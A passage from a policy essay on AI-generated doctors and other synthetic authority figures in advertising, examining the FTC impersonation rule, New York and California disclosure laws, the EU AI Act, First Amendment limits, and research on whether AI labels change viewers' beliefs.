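Since 1 April 2024 the FTC has also had a civil rule against impersonating governments and businesses. Its central provision makes it illegal to "materially and falsely pose as" a government entity, a business, or an officer of either, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. The rule also covers false claims of affiliation, and a scammer can break it without naming a real officer. One of the FTC's examples is someone who claims to be calling from "the Clerk's Office", which implies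 a connection with a court.

A generated "Medicare adviser" selling supplements would therefore break the rule, as would a generated "Pfizer vice president" in an ad unconnected to Pfizer. Maxpread's false chief, Michael Vanes, is a harder case. Under a literal reading of the rule, he falsely posed as an officer of a business. But the FTC wrote the rule to stop people from using someone else's identity, and Maxpread invented an executive for its own company. An invented dermatologist who claims no employer falls outside the rule.

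Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that the FTC had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect and taken down 19 websites that impersonated the agency. Those totals don't show whether any case involved AI-generated video.

The FTC had originally wanted the rule to cover suppliers too. It dropped that part from the final version, then proposed it again on 1 March 2024, the day the rule was published. Under the new proposal, a company would break the rule if it provided goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer would use them for unlawful impersonation. Legal Dive noted that this could affect companies that provide AI tools and payment platforms that help scammers collect money. The proposal would also have banned impersonating individuals, which it defined to include fictitious people. Together, the two changes might have made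 a provider liable for Dr L.

Technology companies and their investors attacked the supplier provision. A December 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists their objections:

- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the change would impose no compliance costs. The FTC had reasoned that existing law already forbids supplying the means of deception.
- Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and TechNet, asked whether the provision would force companies to police their customers and discourage them from developing useful products.
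- The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, argued that a supplier is liable only if it passes on a false statement itself, and that the FTC had no example of one doing so.

The worry about policing is reasonable for a company that sells editing software or web hosting. It is weaker for a video provider, whose system processes the script before it renders the officer. The Abundance Institute's argument also fits a phone company better than a video provider, because a phone company transmits a lie that someone else tells, while the provider's software generates the voice that tells it. The consumer group Truth in Advertising supported liability for suppliers who know of the deception, and its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* also criticizes virtual influencers who "impersonate" individuals.

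In the December notice, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It held a hearing on the proposed ban on impersonating individuals on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Neither provision has become part of the rule. The older principle that a company may not supply the means of deception still applies, but after the Rytr reversal few providers will expect the FTC to use it against them.

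On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering an update to its impersonation rule to address online platforms' part in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads" whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. Optimising means that the platform's software shows an ad to the people it predicts are most likely to respond. For a fake Medicare adviser, those may be the people most likely to believe her. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) notes that the announcement contained no specific wording, so any update is a long way off.

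Holding platforms liable for impersonation ads also faces a legal obstacle in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. The FTC argues that the protection ends when a site recommends or promotes the material. TechFreedom, a technology think tank that filed comments on 30 November, objects in *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that all but one of the appeals courts to decide the question have disagreed. Its president, Berin Szóka, predicts that even the largest platforms would go out of business if people could sue them for recommendations. That seems exaggerated for a rule limited to paid impersonation ads, which platforms already review before running. But Section 230 doesn't distinguish paid from unpaid material, so a narrow rule would meet the same objection in court.

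### When the government makes the figure

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella began as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

False-personation law doesn't apply to Diella, Albania's virtual minister, because the state can't falsely claim its own authority. Diella also wasn't selling anything. The title is still misleading for software, because a minister is someone whom parliament can question and voters can blame. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for Diella, so a person is accountable, though citizens can't tell this from the figure on screen.

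Diella's face and voice came from the actress Anila Bisha. She went to court in early 2026, arguing that she had licensed them for the portal's assistant and never agreed to play a minister. The government rejected her claim. Her complaint resembles Simon Lee's about the gynaecologist, except that the customer who changed the role was a government. An actor whose contract bars political uses might reasonably want it to mention public office too.

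In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson for consular news, modelled on the singer Rosalie Nombre with her agreement. The ministry said from the start that Shi was generated and that its staff wrote her statements. Her videos carry a QR code that links to the text on the ministry's website. The code matters because viewers can no longer assume that a generated official is fake once a government uses one. But a scammer could copy Shi and change the code, so it protects only viewers who check the address it opens.

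## Disclosure: what the law requires and what labels achieve

Ukraine's foreign ministry chose to tell viewers that Victoria Shi is AI-generated. New York now requires advertisers to disclose when people in their ads are AI-generated, and California will from 1 January 2027. Disclosure appeals to lawmakers because sellers can keep their videos while viewers get a notice that lets them judge for themselves. The protection this gives viewers depends on the notice's wording and how they respond to it.

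### New York and California

New York's disclosure rule, set out in New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), is part of section 396-b of the General Business Law and took effect on 9 June 2026. A business that creates an ad for its product or service must "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer in it, meaning a digital figure intended to pass for a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. The duty applies only if the business has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer, so a shop that buys a finished ad from an agency and never asks how it was made may not have to disclose. The law exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, and most ads for films, games and other expressive works.

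The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the statute neither defines a single violation nor names an enforcer, though the law firm expects the state's attorney general to enforce it. Suppose a seller ran 200 unlabelled ads in New York, about as many as the antifungal seller had on Meta. The penalty would be $1,000 + 199 × $5,000 = $996,000 if each ad counts as a violation, but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one.

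Other parts of the law are just as unclear. Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* notes that the law doesn't define "conspicuous", that visual effects made without AI can count as synthetic performers, and that digital extras may too. *NY "Synthetic Performer" Law Goes into Effect* (Mon, 2026) also lists whether a generated face in a crowd needs a notice as an unanswered question.

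California's SB 1050, which Governor Newsom signed on 16 September 2026, covers only ads in which the synthetic performer appears "prominently". GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the final text. A performer appears prominently by demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the narration or sales message, or illustrating or reacting to that message, so a generated crowd that does none of these things needs no notice. A voice alone can be a synthetic performer, so a radio ad read by a generated "pharmacist" needs a notice in California but not in New York. SB 1050 has no actual-knowledge requirement. The notice must use wording close to either "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted".

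An unlabelled ad counts as false advertising in California. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and people injured by an ad can sue to stop it and recover their money (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1050 (Ashby)*, 2026).

New York puts the duty on a business that advertises its own goods, and California puts it on someone who both creates an ad and causes its publication. A provider only renders the video, so neither state's duty falls on it. Platforms also have few obligations. New York exempts the media that carry an ad, and California requires them to remove an ad only after a court has ruled against it and someone has served them with the order. A seller with no postal address could probably finish a social media campaign before a platform had to remove its ads.

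Both laws also seem not to cover many stock avatars. A figure is a synthetic performer only if nobody could recognise it as an identifiable person, and stock avatars often have a real actor's face. On a literal reading, the fake gynaecologist with the actor Simon Lee's face would need no label, but a wholly generated one reading the same script would. A seller could therefore avoid the label by choosing an avatar with a real actor's face.

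### California's bill on AI-generated doctors

A second California bill, SB 1146, would have required a notice in any health product ad that showed an AI-generated health care provider, whether copied from a real person or invented. Senator Lena Gonzalez wrote the bill, and the California Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, sponsored it.

The required wording changed three times. As introduced, the bill asked only for a statement that the person was AI-generated. The March version, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1146 (Gonzalez)* (2026), also required the ad to state that the person shown "is not a health care provider". The notice had to stay on screen for the whole video. That wording would have been untrue in an ad that cloned a real cardiologist, and in April the bill's author agreed to replace it with a statement that no human health care provider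 was depicted. The April amendments also made clear that the bill covered wholly invented doctors. The earlier text referred to "identifiably depicted" people and might not have covered them.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146 (Gonzalez)* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, which let advertisers state either that the provider was AI-generated or that no human provider was depicted. The earlier version required both statements. Most advertisers would presumably choose the first, since it doesn't contradict the impression a white coat gives that the figure is a doctor. The June version also no longer required the notice to stay on screen throughout.

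The March and April versions exempted a licensed professional's avatar if the person copied was licensed in the profession shown, had consented beforehand and agreed with every statement in the ad. The exemption was sensible because such an ad carries a real doctor's opinion. It also required more than likeness law does, since the professional had to agree to the script as well as to the use of their face. CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026) shows that the June amendments deleted the exemption, so even a doctor's own approved avatar would have needed a label.

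The Senate passed SB 1146 by 36 votes to 0 on 18 May 2026, and two Assembly committees approved it by 15–0 and 11–1. No organisation registered opposition with the Assembly's privacy committee. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, held it on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). The last day to pass bills in the legislature's two-year session was 31 August, according to Jablon and Malouf's *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (2026). The bill is therefore dead, and Gonzalez or another legislator would have to introduce a new one.

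SB 1050 covers more ads because SB 1146 failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) describes a clause that would have left ads with AI-generated health care providers to SB 1146 if both bills passed. The final text of SB 1050 has no such clause, so an ad with an AI-generated doctor must carry the same notice as an ad with an AI-generated woman trying on sunglasses.

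### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a "deep fake" must clearly disclose that the content is artificial, no later than when a viewer first sees it. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 also requires companies that provide generation tools to put a machine-readable mark in the tools' output. The amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules this summer gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the mark for tools already on the market.

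The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Dr L, from the antifungal ads, does not resemble any existing person. If "existing persons" means particular individuals, her face alone isn't a deep fake.

The EU AI Act's labelling rules arguably cover a video of an invented doctor because of what else the video shows. An ad usually shows a real product, and it may also show a real hospital, a university's crest or a ministry's emblem. A video in which the doctor holds up a pen that is actually on sale resembles an existing object and falsely appears to record a real recommendation. A weaker argument is that she resembles existing persons in general, and that the Act's preamble lists consumer deception among the risks behind these rules.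 Every realistic face would then qualify, and the word "existing" would be redundant. A seller in the EU would be unwise to leave out the label on the theory that the doctor doesn't exist.

The American and European rules thus have opposite gaps. Simon Lee's avatar resembles an existing person, so it fits the European definition easily and the American ones badly. Dr L does not resemble an existing person, and so fits the American definitions easily and the European one badly.

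| Rule | Who must disclose | Trigger | Wording | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 396-b | The business advertising its product | A synthetic performer anywhere in a visual ad, with actual knowledge | None prescribed | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1050 | Whoever creates the ad and causes its publication | A synthetic performer, including a voice, used prominently | "Synthetic performer" or "no human performer", or similar | $2,500 per violation in a prosecutor's suit |
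| California, SB 1146 (June 2026 version, never enacted) | Whoever creates the ad or has it created | A generated or cloned health care provider selling a health product | AI-generated, or no human provider depicted | As for SB 1050 |
| EU, Article 50 | The professional user of the AI system | A deep fake | That the content is artificially generated or manipulated | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

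### How wide the duty should be

The sponsors of SB 1050 wanted to inform consumers and protect performers. In *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom argues that people deserve to know when whoever is selling to them "isn't a person at all". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which helped to write the bill, also told legislators that disclosure would protect performers by giving advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing them. Senator Angelique Ashby, the bill's author, overstated its effect when she described it as "disallowing AI to replace real people". The text states that nothing in it restricts the creation of synthetic content.

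The concern for jobs helps explain the wording. Viewers who read "No human performer is depicted" learn that no actor got the part, which is what a union wants them to know, but patients still don't know whether to trust the medical advice.

Advertisers objected to both laws. The American Association of Advertising Agencies complained that New York's law was "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process" (Huamani, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, 2026). After SB 1050 passed, the industry complained that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost, *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026).

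The most detailed objections came in June from a coalition led by TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives. It wanted a label only where a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. It warned that people would otherwise see labels on everything and learn to ignore them. Its examples of uses that should not need a label included blurred figures in the background and a generated hand modelling a product accurately. It also asked for 30 days to correct mistakes, a $25,000 cap on penalties and no lawsuits by private individuals.

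The coalition got some of what it wanted. The final law covers only generative AI rather than all "computational techniques", applies only to figures that give a realistic impression of a human and appear prominently, and doesn't specify where on the screen the notice must go. But legislators added audio ads, which an earlier draft had left out, and rejected the deception test. TechNet (2026) and its allies still opposed the bill in an August alert to legislators, arguing that a spoken notice uses up scarce airtime and that "prominently" covers even a figure who only reacts to a sales message. Their fear of private lawsuits is probably exaggerated, since the Assembly committee expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases.

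Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, makes a better case for a narrow duty to disclose. In California, an ad needs an "actor portrayal" notice only when viewers would otherwise believe they were hearing from a real customer. By analogy, a synthetic performer would need a label only in an ad framed as a genuine testimonial or professional endorsement, and not in one that shows a generated family eating breakfast.

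The two sides disagree less about the invented doctor than it seems, because Reason's narrower rule would still cover her. TechNet's might not, although its letter lists "fake endorsements" among the things TechNet wants to prevent. In the antifungal ad, an AI-generated dermatologist accurately describes a good gel. Viewers are deceived about who recommends the gel, but arguably not about any claim or characteristic of the gel itself. MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) describes a bill with the same weakness. The bill requires disclosure when AI material misleads people about the nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services. A narrow law has to mention endorsers explicitly to address the main problem.

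### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Advertising has weaker protection than political speech. *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities, set the test for restricting ads. Misleading ads and ads for illegal activity have no protection. To restrict any other ad, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

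An easier test applies to many compulsory notices. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that. A state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. California's legislature clearly had this test in mind when it wrote SB 1050, which opens by declaring its notice "purely factual".

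In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California notice similar to "this is not a doctor". The law required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state, on their premises and in their ads, that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities. The Court found that California had offered only a hypothetical reason for the rule, and that the burden was too great, since a two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. A notice about AI-generated doctors would be easier to defend because investigators have documented hundreds of deceptive ads. Its size would still matter, since in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up a fifth of every sugary drink ad.

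SB 1050 is more open to legal challenge when the synthetic performer endorses nothing. The Senate Judiciary Committee justified it partly on the ground that consumers may want to consider whether a company uses human actors. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify requiring labels on milk from cows given a growth hormone. The court has since limited that decision to laws with no other purpose, and California's laws have other purposes. Still, the argument for telling viewers that no doctor recommends a medicine is much stronger than the argument for telling them that no real person modelled a hat. Cooley also thinks the federal government may oppose New York's law, since President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI rules on the day Governor Hochul signed the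 law.

Whether a ban on invented doctors would be harder to defend than a label depends on whether the label would work. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court told the Food and Drug Administration that it couldn't reject health claims for dietary supplements as potentially misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would fix them. But the court left room for the agency to show with evidence that disclaimers would confuse people and fail to correct the deception. The government may ban an ad that remains misleading even with a label.

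### Whether people notice and understand labels

Most experiments on labels make the label hard to miss, so they are weak evidence of whether people would notice one on a phone. Research on sponsored articles is more useful. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a labeled ad written as an article, and fewer than 8% identified it as an ad. When they tracked the eyes of another group, 90% looked at a disclosure in the middle of the article, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top. A small line above a talking doctor may be just as easy to miss. SB 1050's requirement that the notice be "difficult to miss" is therefore important, while New York requires a "conspicuous" disclosure but doesn't define the word, which leaves a good deal to the advertiser's judgment.

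A general warning that some videos are synthetic does not replace a label on the particular video. IHPL (2026), a health policy institute at Loma Linda University, supported SB 1146, arguing that people often fail to spot synthetic video even when warned. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, and only 21.6% picked out the fake without also choosing a genuine video.

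In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to no label. Labels on a social media post made people more likely to believe it was AI-made, but had no significant effect on their willingness to like, comment on or share it.

The wording of a label affects what people infer from it. Epstein, Fang and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in five countries which posts various terms should apply to (*What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, 2023). People matched "AI generated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. So viewers don't read "AI generated" as a warning that the message is false, and they are right, since much AI-made content is accurate.

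### Whether a label reduces the influence

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. In the two labelled groups, 94.6% believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

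This result doesn't apply directly to Dr L. The messages were reasoned text, and people can weigh an argument without caring who made it, whereas a white-coat ad relies more on the speaker. The experiment also described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than "synthetic performer". On the other hand, participants were paying attention and nearly all accepted the label, which an advertiser can't expect from people who see its small print.

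Viewers can also be influenced by a video they know is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. Many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The samples were small, and a fake confession is more vivid than routine medical advice. But the finding counts against any rule that relies on viewers to disregard what they have just seen.

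Other experiments found that AI labels do some good. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a physician, and were less willing to follow it. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a doctor ad, and it suggests that viewers who understand that AI produced the advice may discount it. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), Lee, Todri and colleagues found that disclosing AI involvement made ads about a third less effective, which gives sellers who expect such a loss a good reason to leave the label off.

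AI labels also lower trust in honest content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false. A "false" label had about three times the effect. If the same holds for video, an AI label would make a hospital's accurate explainer and an antifungal scam seem less accurate by roughly the same small amount.

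Labels have little effect, and that effect may not last. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found that under some conditions, people who get a persuasive message along with a reason to distrust it become more persuaded over time, because they remember the message better than the reason. The increase was larger when the reason came after the message, so a notice probably works less well on a video's last frame than at its start.

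Labels may even help sellers who don't use them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. In one experiment with 1,568 people, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had warnings. When some did, they were willing to share 16.1% of the marked ones and 36.2% of the unmarked ones. Once reputable advertisers label their synthetic performers, viewers may likewise assume that an unlabelled doctor is real. This would help dishonest sellers, such as the antifungal seller who invented 50,000 satisfied customers, because they are unlikely to add labels voluntarily.

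### "Made with AI" and "this is not a doctor"

An "AI-generated" label corrects viewers' beliefs about how a video was made, but they can accept the label and still believe that a doctor recommends the product, which is the belief that sells it. They might reasonably assume that the figure is a real doctor's avatar, or that a doctor wrote the script and used software to present it, since both happen. The labels "No human performer is depicted" and "no human health care provider is depicted" have the same defect, because a doctor who isn't depicted may still have approved the ad.

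To remove the false impression, a notice would have to read something like "This is not a doctor, and no doctor has assessed this product." None of the laws requires this. SB 1146 came closest in March, but its drafters dropped the wording, partly because they wanted one sentence to cover both clones of real people and invented people, though they could have required a different sentence for each.

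No experiment seems to have compared these notices on a synthetic doctor selling a product. The comparison could easily be added to the white-coat experiment that research on authority already needs. Some viewers would see the generated doctor without a label, some with "AI-generated" and some with "not a doctor", and researchers would count how many in each group bought the product. I suspect "not a doctor" would work best, but research on supplement labels gives reason for caution. American supplement labels that make claims about the body's functions must state that the Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated them. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2015 and found that such disclaimers did not reliably convey their message.

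Relying on a notice is also open to a legal objection, because the FTC's guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), allows a disclosure to qualify a claim but not to cure a false one. Protzmann, of the National Advertising Division, takes the same view of invented endorsements. If a figure says "I'm Dr L" above a caption denying it, the caption contradicts the false claim but does not cure it.

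The best argument for the weaker "AI-generated" label is that it gives the state an easier case against dishonest sellers, even if viewers of honest ads ignore it. In a deception case, a prosecutor has to show what the ad implied and why it mattered to buyers. Under SB 1050, the prosecutor only has to show that the prominent performer was synthetic and that the notice was missing or inadequate. Provenance data can help show that the performer was synthetic.

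The stronger notice would lead most sellers to use an ordinary presenter instead of a synthetic doctor. Few would want the white coat, clinic and medical title if they had to state on the same screen that the speaker isn't a doctor and that no doctor has looked at the product. A law that required this notice in legible text would come close to banning synthetic doctors in ads, though a seller could still use one who is openly fictional.

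## Fiction, training and satire

An openly fictional doctor does not deceive viewers, however real she looks. People watching a hospital drama know that the surgeon is not a real doctor. Philip Sidney made a similar defence of poets in the sixteenth century, writing that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". Fiction is honest when viewers know they are watching a story and nobody asks them to rely on the character's position. The antifungal ads meet neither condition.

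Fiction can change what people believe. In 2008 the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health policy organisation, surveyed viewers of *Grey's Anatomy* about an episode in which a pregnant woman with HIV learns that treatment would almost certainly protect her baby. Before the episode, 15% of viewers knew that treatment gave a more than 90% chance of a healthy baby. Afterwards 61% did, and six weeks later 45% still did. Drama can also mislead. Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996) studied resuscitations in three American television programmes, two of them hospital dramas, and found that 67% of the patients appeared to survive until they left hospital, far more than in real life. The scripts were inaccurate, but the programmes weren't using a doctor's standing to sell anything.

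### What a limit should leave alone

Tilly Norwood, the best-known AI-generated performer, first appeared in 2025 in a scripted comedy sketch about television executives in which the whole cast was generated. For now, labour agreements restrict such casting more than consumer law does. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1050, SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the studios bars synthetic performers unless they bring "significant additional value" to a production, and producers must bargain with the union first.

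Medical schools have used invented patients since 1963, when the neurologist Howard Barrows taught an artist's model to imitate a woman with multiple sclerosis. Software can now play the patient. A 2019 review by Kononowicz and colleagues covered 51 trials with 4,696 participants and found that virtual patients taught knowledge about as well as traditional methods and taught skills better. Employers use similar exercises. In 2019 the training company Talespin demonstrated Barry, a virtual employee whom managers could practise firing.

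Barry and the patients hold no position of trust, so a rule about authority figures would hardly affect them. But some exercises need an authority figure who is wrong. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operation where senior colleagues made questionable decisions, then taught them how to object. In a later simulation, the trainees challenged the senior doctors more often. The exercise trains people to resist the kind of pressure that Milgram's experimenter applied, and it works only if the senior doctor is convincing and gives bad orders.

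Public-information films differ from fiction because they ask viewers to rely on what they hear. In 2024 the World Health Organization launched S.A.R.A.H., a generated woman who answers questions about healthy living. The presentation is honest in one important respect, because the WHO does stand behind the character. Its answers must also be accurate, and Bloomberg found soon after the launch that some weren't. When the content is accurate, a generated presenter may do as well as a filmed one, as the dental experiment suggested.

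Parody often requires imitating an authority. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the look of his local police department's page in Parma, Ohio, and posted absurd announcements. Some people called the police about it. The police arrested him, a jury acquitted him, and he lost his lawsuit against the officers. *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, supported him in a brief to the Supreme Court. The newspaper argued that parody works by briefly fooling the reader, so a label at the top would spoil it. The Court declined to hear the case.

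Satirists also invent experts. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the lawyers for the political satirist Christopher Kohls, quotes Elon Musk citing a "renowned world authority", a professor whose name is a crude pun, to assure his followers that parody is legal. In 1997 the British comedy series *Brass Eye* invented a drug called "cake" and a campaign against it. Celebrities recorded solemn warnings, and the MP David Amess asked a question about the drug in the House of Commons. The guests could fairly resent being deceived, but the programme's viewers knew it was a joke.

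Advertisers also use plainly fictional professionals. Since 2020 the American insurer Progressive has run commercials with "Dr. Rick", a self-styled "parenta-life coach" who helps new homeowners stop turning into their parents. An actor plays him, and an AI-generated version would be no more deceptive.

### The reasonable-viewer test

The reasonable-viewer test depends on how an ordinary member of the intended audience would understand a video. It resembles the standard in the FTC's deception policy, under which an ad can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people see through it.

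A limit on synthetic authority figures should apply only if viewers would think they were getting the judgment of someone who really holds the position and the video encourages them to rely on that judgment. Whether viewers can tell that the face is generated matters much less. A viewer may mistake an AI-generated surgeon in a drama for a human actress and still understand that the character is not a real surgeon giving medical advice.

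Dr. Rick passes easily because his therapy is a joke, and even someone who took him for a psychologist would have no reason to trust a psychologist's opinion of home insurance. But the comic tone wouldn't protect an ad in which he broke off from the joke to recommend a particular sleeping pill as a doctor, because many viewers would take the recommendation seriously.

A soap-opera doctor who sells medicine is a closer case. The Vicks cough syrup commercials, in which the actor said he was not a doctor, narrowly pass because few viewers could have thought a physician was advising them. A generated doctor from a new online drama would usually fail without a similar disclaimer, since most people who saw the ad wouldn't know the drama and so wouldn't know she was a character.

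A drama can also be an advertisement. In 2017 the soap opera *General Hospital* gave a character a rare blood cancer, in a storyline developed with Incyte, a company that makes a drug for that disease. Viewers knew that the doctors were actors, but were less likely to know that a drug company had an interest in what they said. If a limit exempted everything with a plot, the antifungal seller could put Dr L in a two-minute soap opera about toenail fungus. The limit should therefore depend on whether the maker is using the character to recommend a real product to the audience, whatever the story.

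A training clip's meaning can change when somebody reposts it. In 2018 a video spread on WhatsApp in which a BBC newsreader appeared to announce a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. An Irish company had made it two years earlier as a psychometric test of how its clients would react to a disaster. The YouTube version carried a notice that it was fictional, but people shared it by phone without the notice, and the BBC had to tell the public that the bulletin was fake.

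The test's result differs between the company's clients and the WhatsApp audience because it depends on who is watching and what they have been told. The company did nothing wrong by making the clip, and a provider asked to render a similar one today would have no reason to refuse. Whoever removes the notice and presents the clip as news is responsible for the deception. Makers can make this harder, for example by keeping the words "training exercise" on screen throughout, because a caption or an opening title is easy to cut. Doing so barely affects a training video but could ruin a parody.

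### Exemptions for expressive works

The labelling laws in New York and California apply only to ads, so they don't cover films, games or training videos themselves. New York State Senate's *Section 396-B* (2025) also exempts ads for films, television programmes, documentaries, video games and similar works, provided that the use of a synthetic performer is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". California's SB 1050, as GovBuddy reproduces it, has a nearly identical exemption that also covers ads for audio works, such as radio plays.

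The consistency condition prevents the most obvious abuse. A trailer may show a generated surgeon operating, as she does in the film. If she turns to the camera and recommends an eye drop, the trailer is using her in a way the film doesn't, and it is no longer only an ad for the film.

The laws are weaker on documentaries. A seller could make a free "documentary" in which an invented dermatologist claims to expose the truth about nail fungus, then run unlabelled ads for it in which she plays the same part. The seller could argue that both states exempt those ads. A California prosecutor would have a good reply, because that state's law defines an advertisement as anything intended or reasonably expected to induce a purchase. That definition would cover the documentary if it leads viewers to a shop. No court has ruled on this yet.

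An older California law that protects the likenesses of dead celebrities deals with this problem. It exempts plays, books, films and other expressive works. But as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, a work loses this exemption if the celebrity's heirs prove that the use is so directly connected with a product that it amounts to advertising. Legislators could add a similar exception to the labelling laws without affecting genuine drama.

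Neither state exempts comedy. A realistic AI-generated Dr. Rick would need a notice in both, although he is a good example of the ads that, in TechNet's words, "deceive no one". The notice would be a small burden for an insurer, but the requirement shows that the exemptions depend on the type of thing being advertised, not on whether anyone is likely to be misled.

### False and satirical speech in American courts

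American governments have limited power to punish people just for lying. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made the claim a crime even if he gained nothing by it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional.

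Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) records that Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices, and that Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Kennedy's opinion rejected the idea that falsity alone removes First Amendment protection. He feared that if the government could punish this lie, it could draw up an "endless list of subjects" on which lying was a crime. Breyer applied a less demanding standard and thought a narrower law could have achieved the same purpose. Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that even Alvarez's lawyer couldn't name any truthful speech the law would discourage.

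Alvarez's false claim resembles an invented doctor's because both borrow an honour or qualification that other people earned. But Kennedy's opinion left the government free to punish false claims made to commit fraud or obtain money. Congress responded with a new Stolen Valor Act in 2013. Hudson notes in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* that the new Act covers only people who lie about their military service to gain money, property or another tangible benefit. A law against using invented doctors to sell medicine would likewise punish false claims made to obtain money.

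Synthetic doctors who sell nothing are harder for the state to regulate. Most of the TikTok accounts Science Feedback found had no product. If their owners earn nothing from them, a ban on the false title alone would closely resemble the law the Court struck down. The Whitmore channel is much easier to regulate because it sells an e-book.

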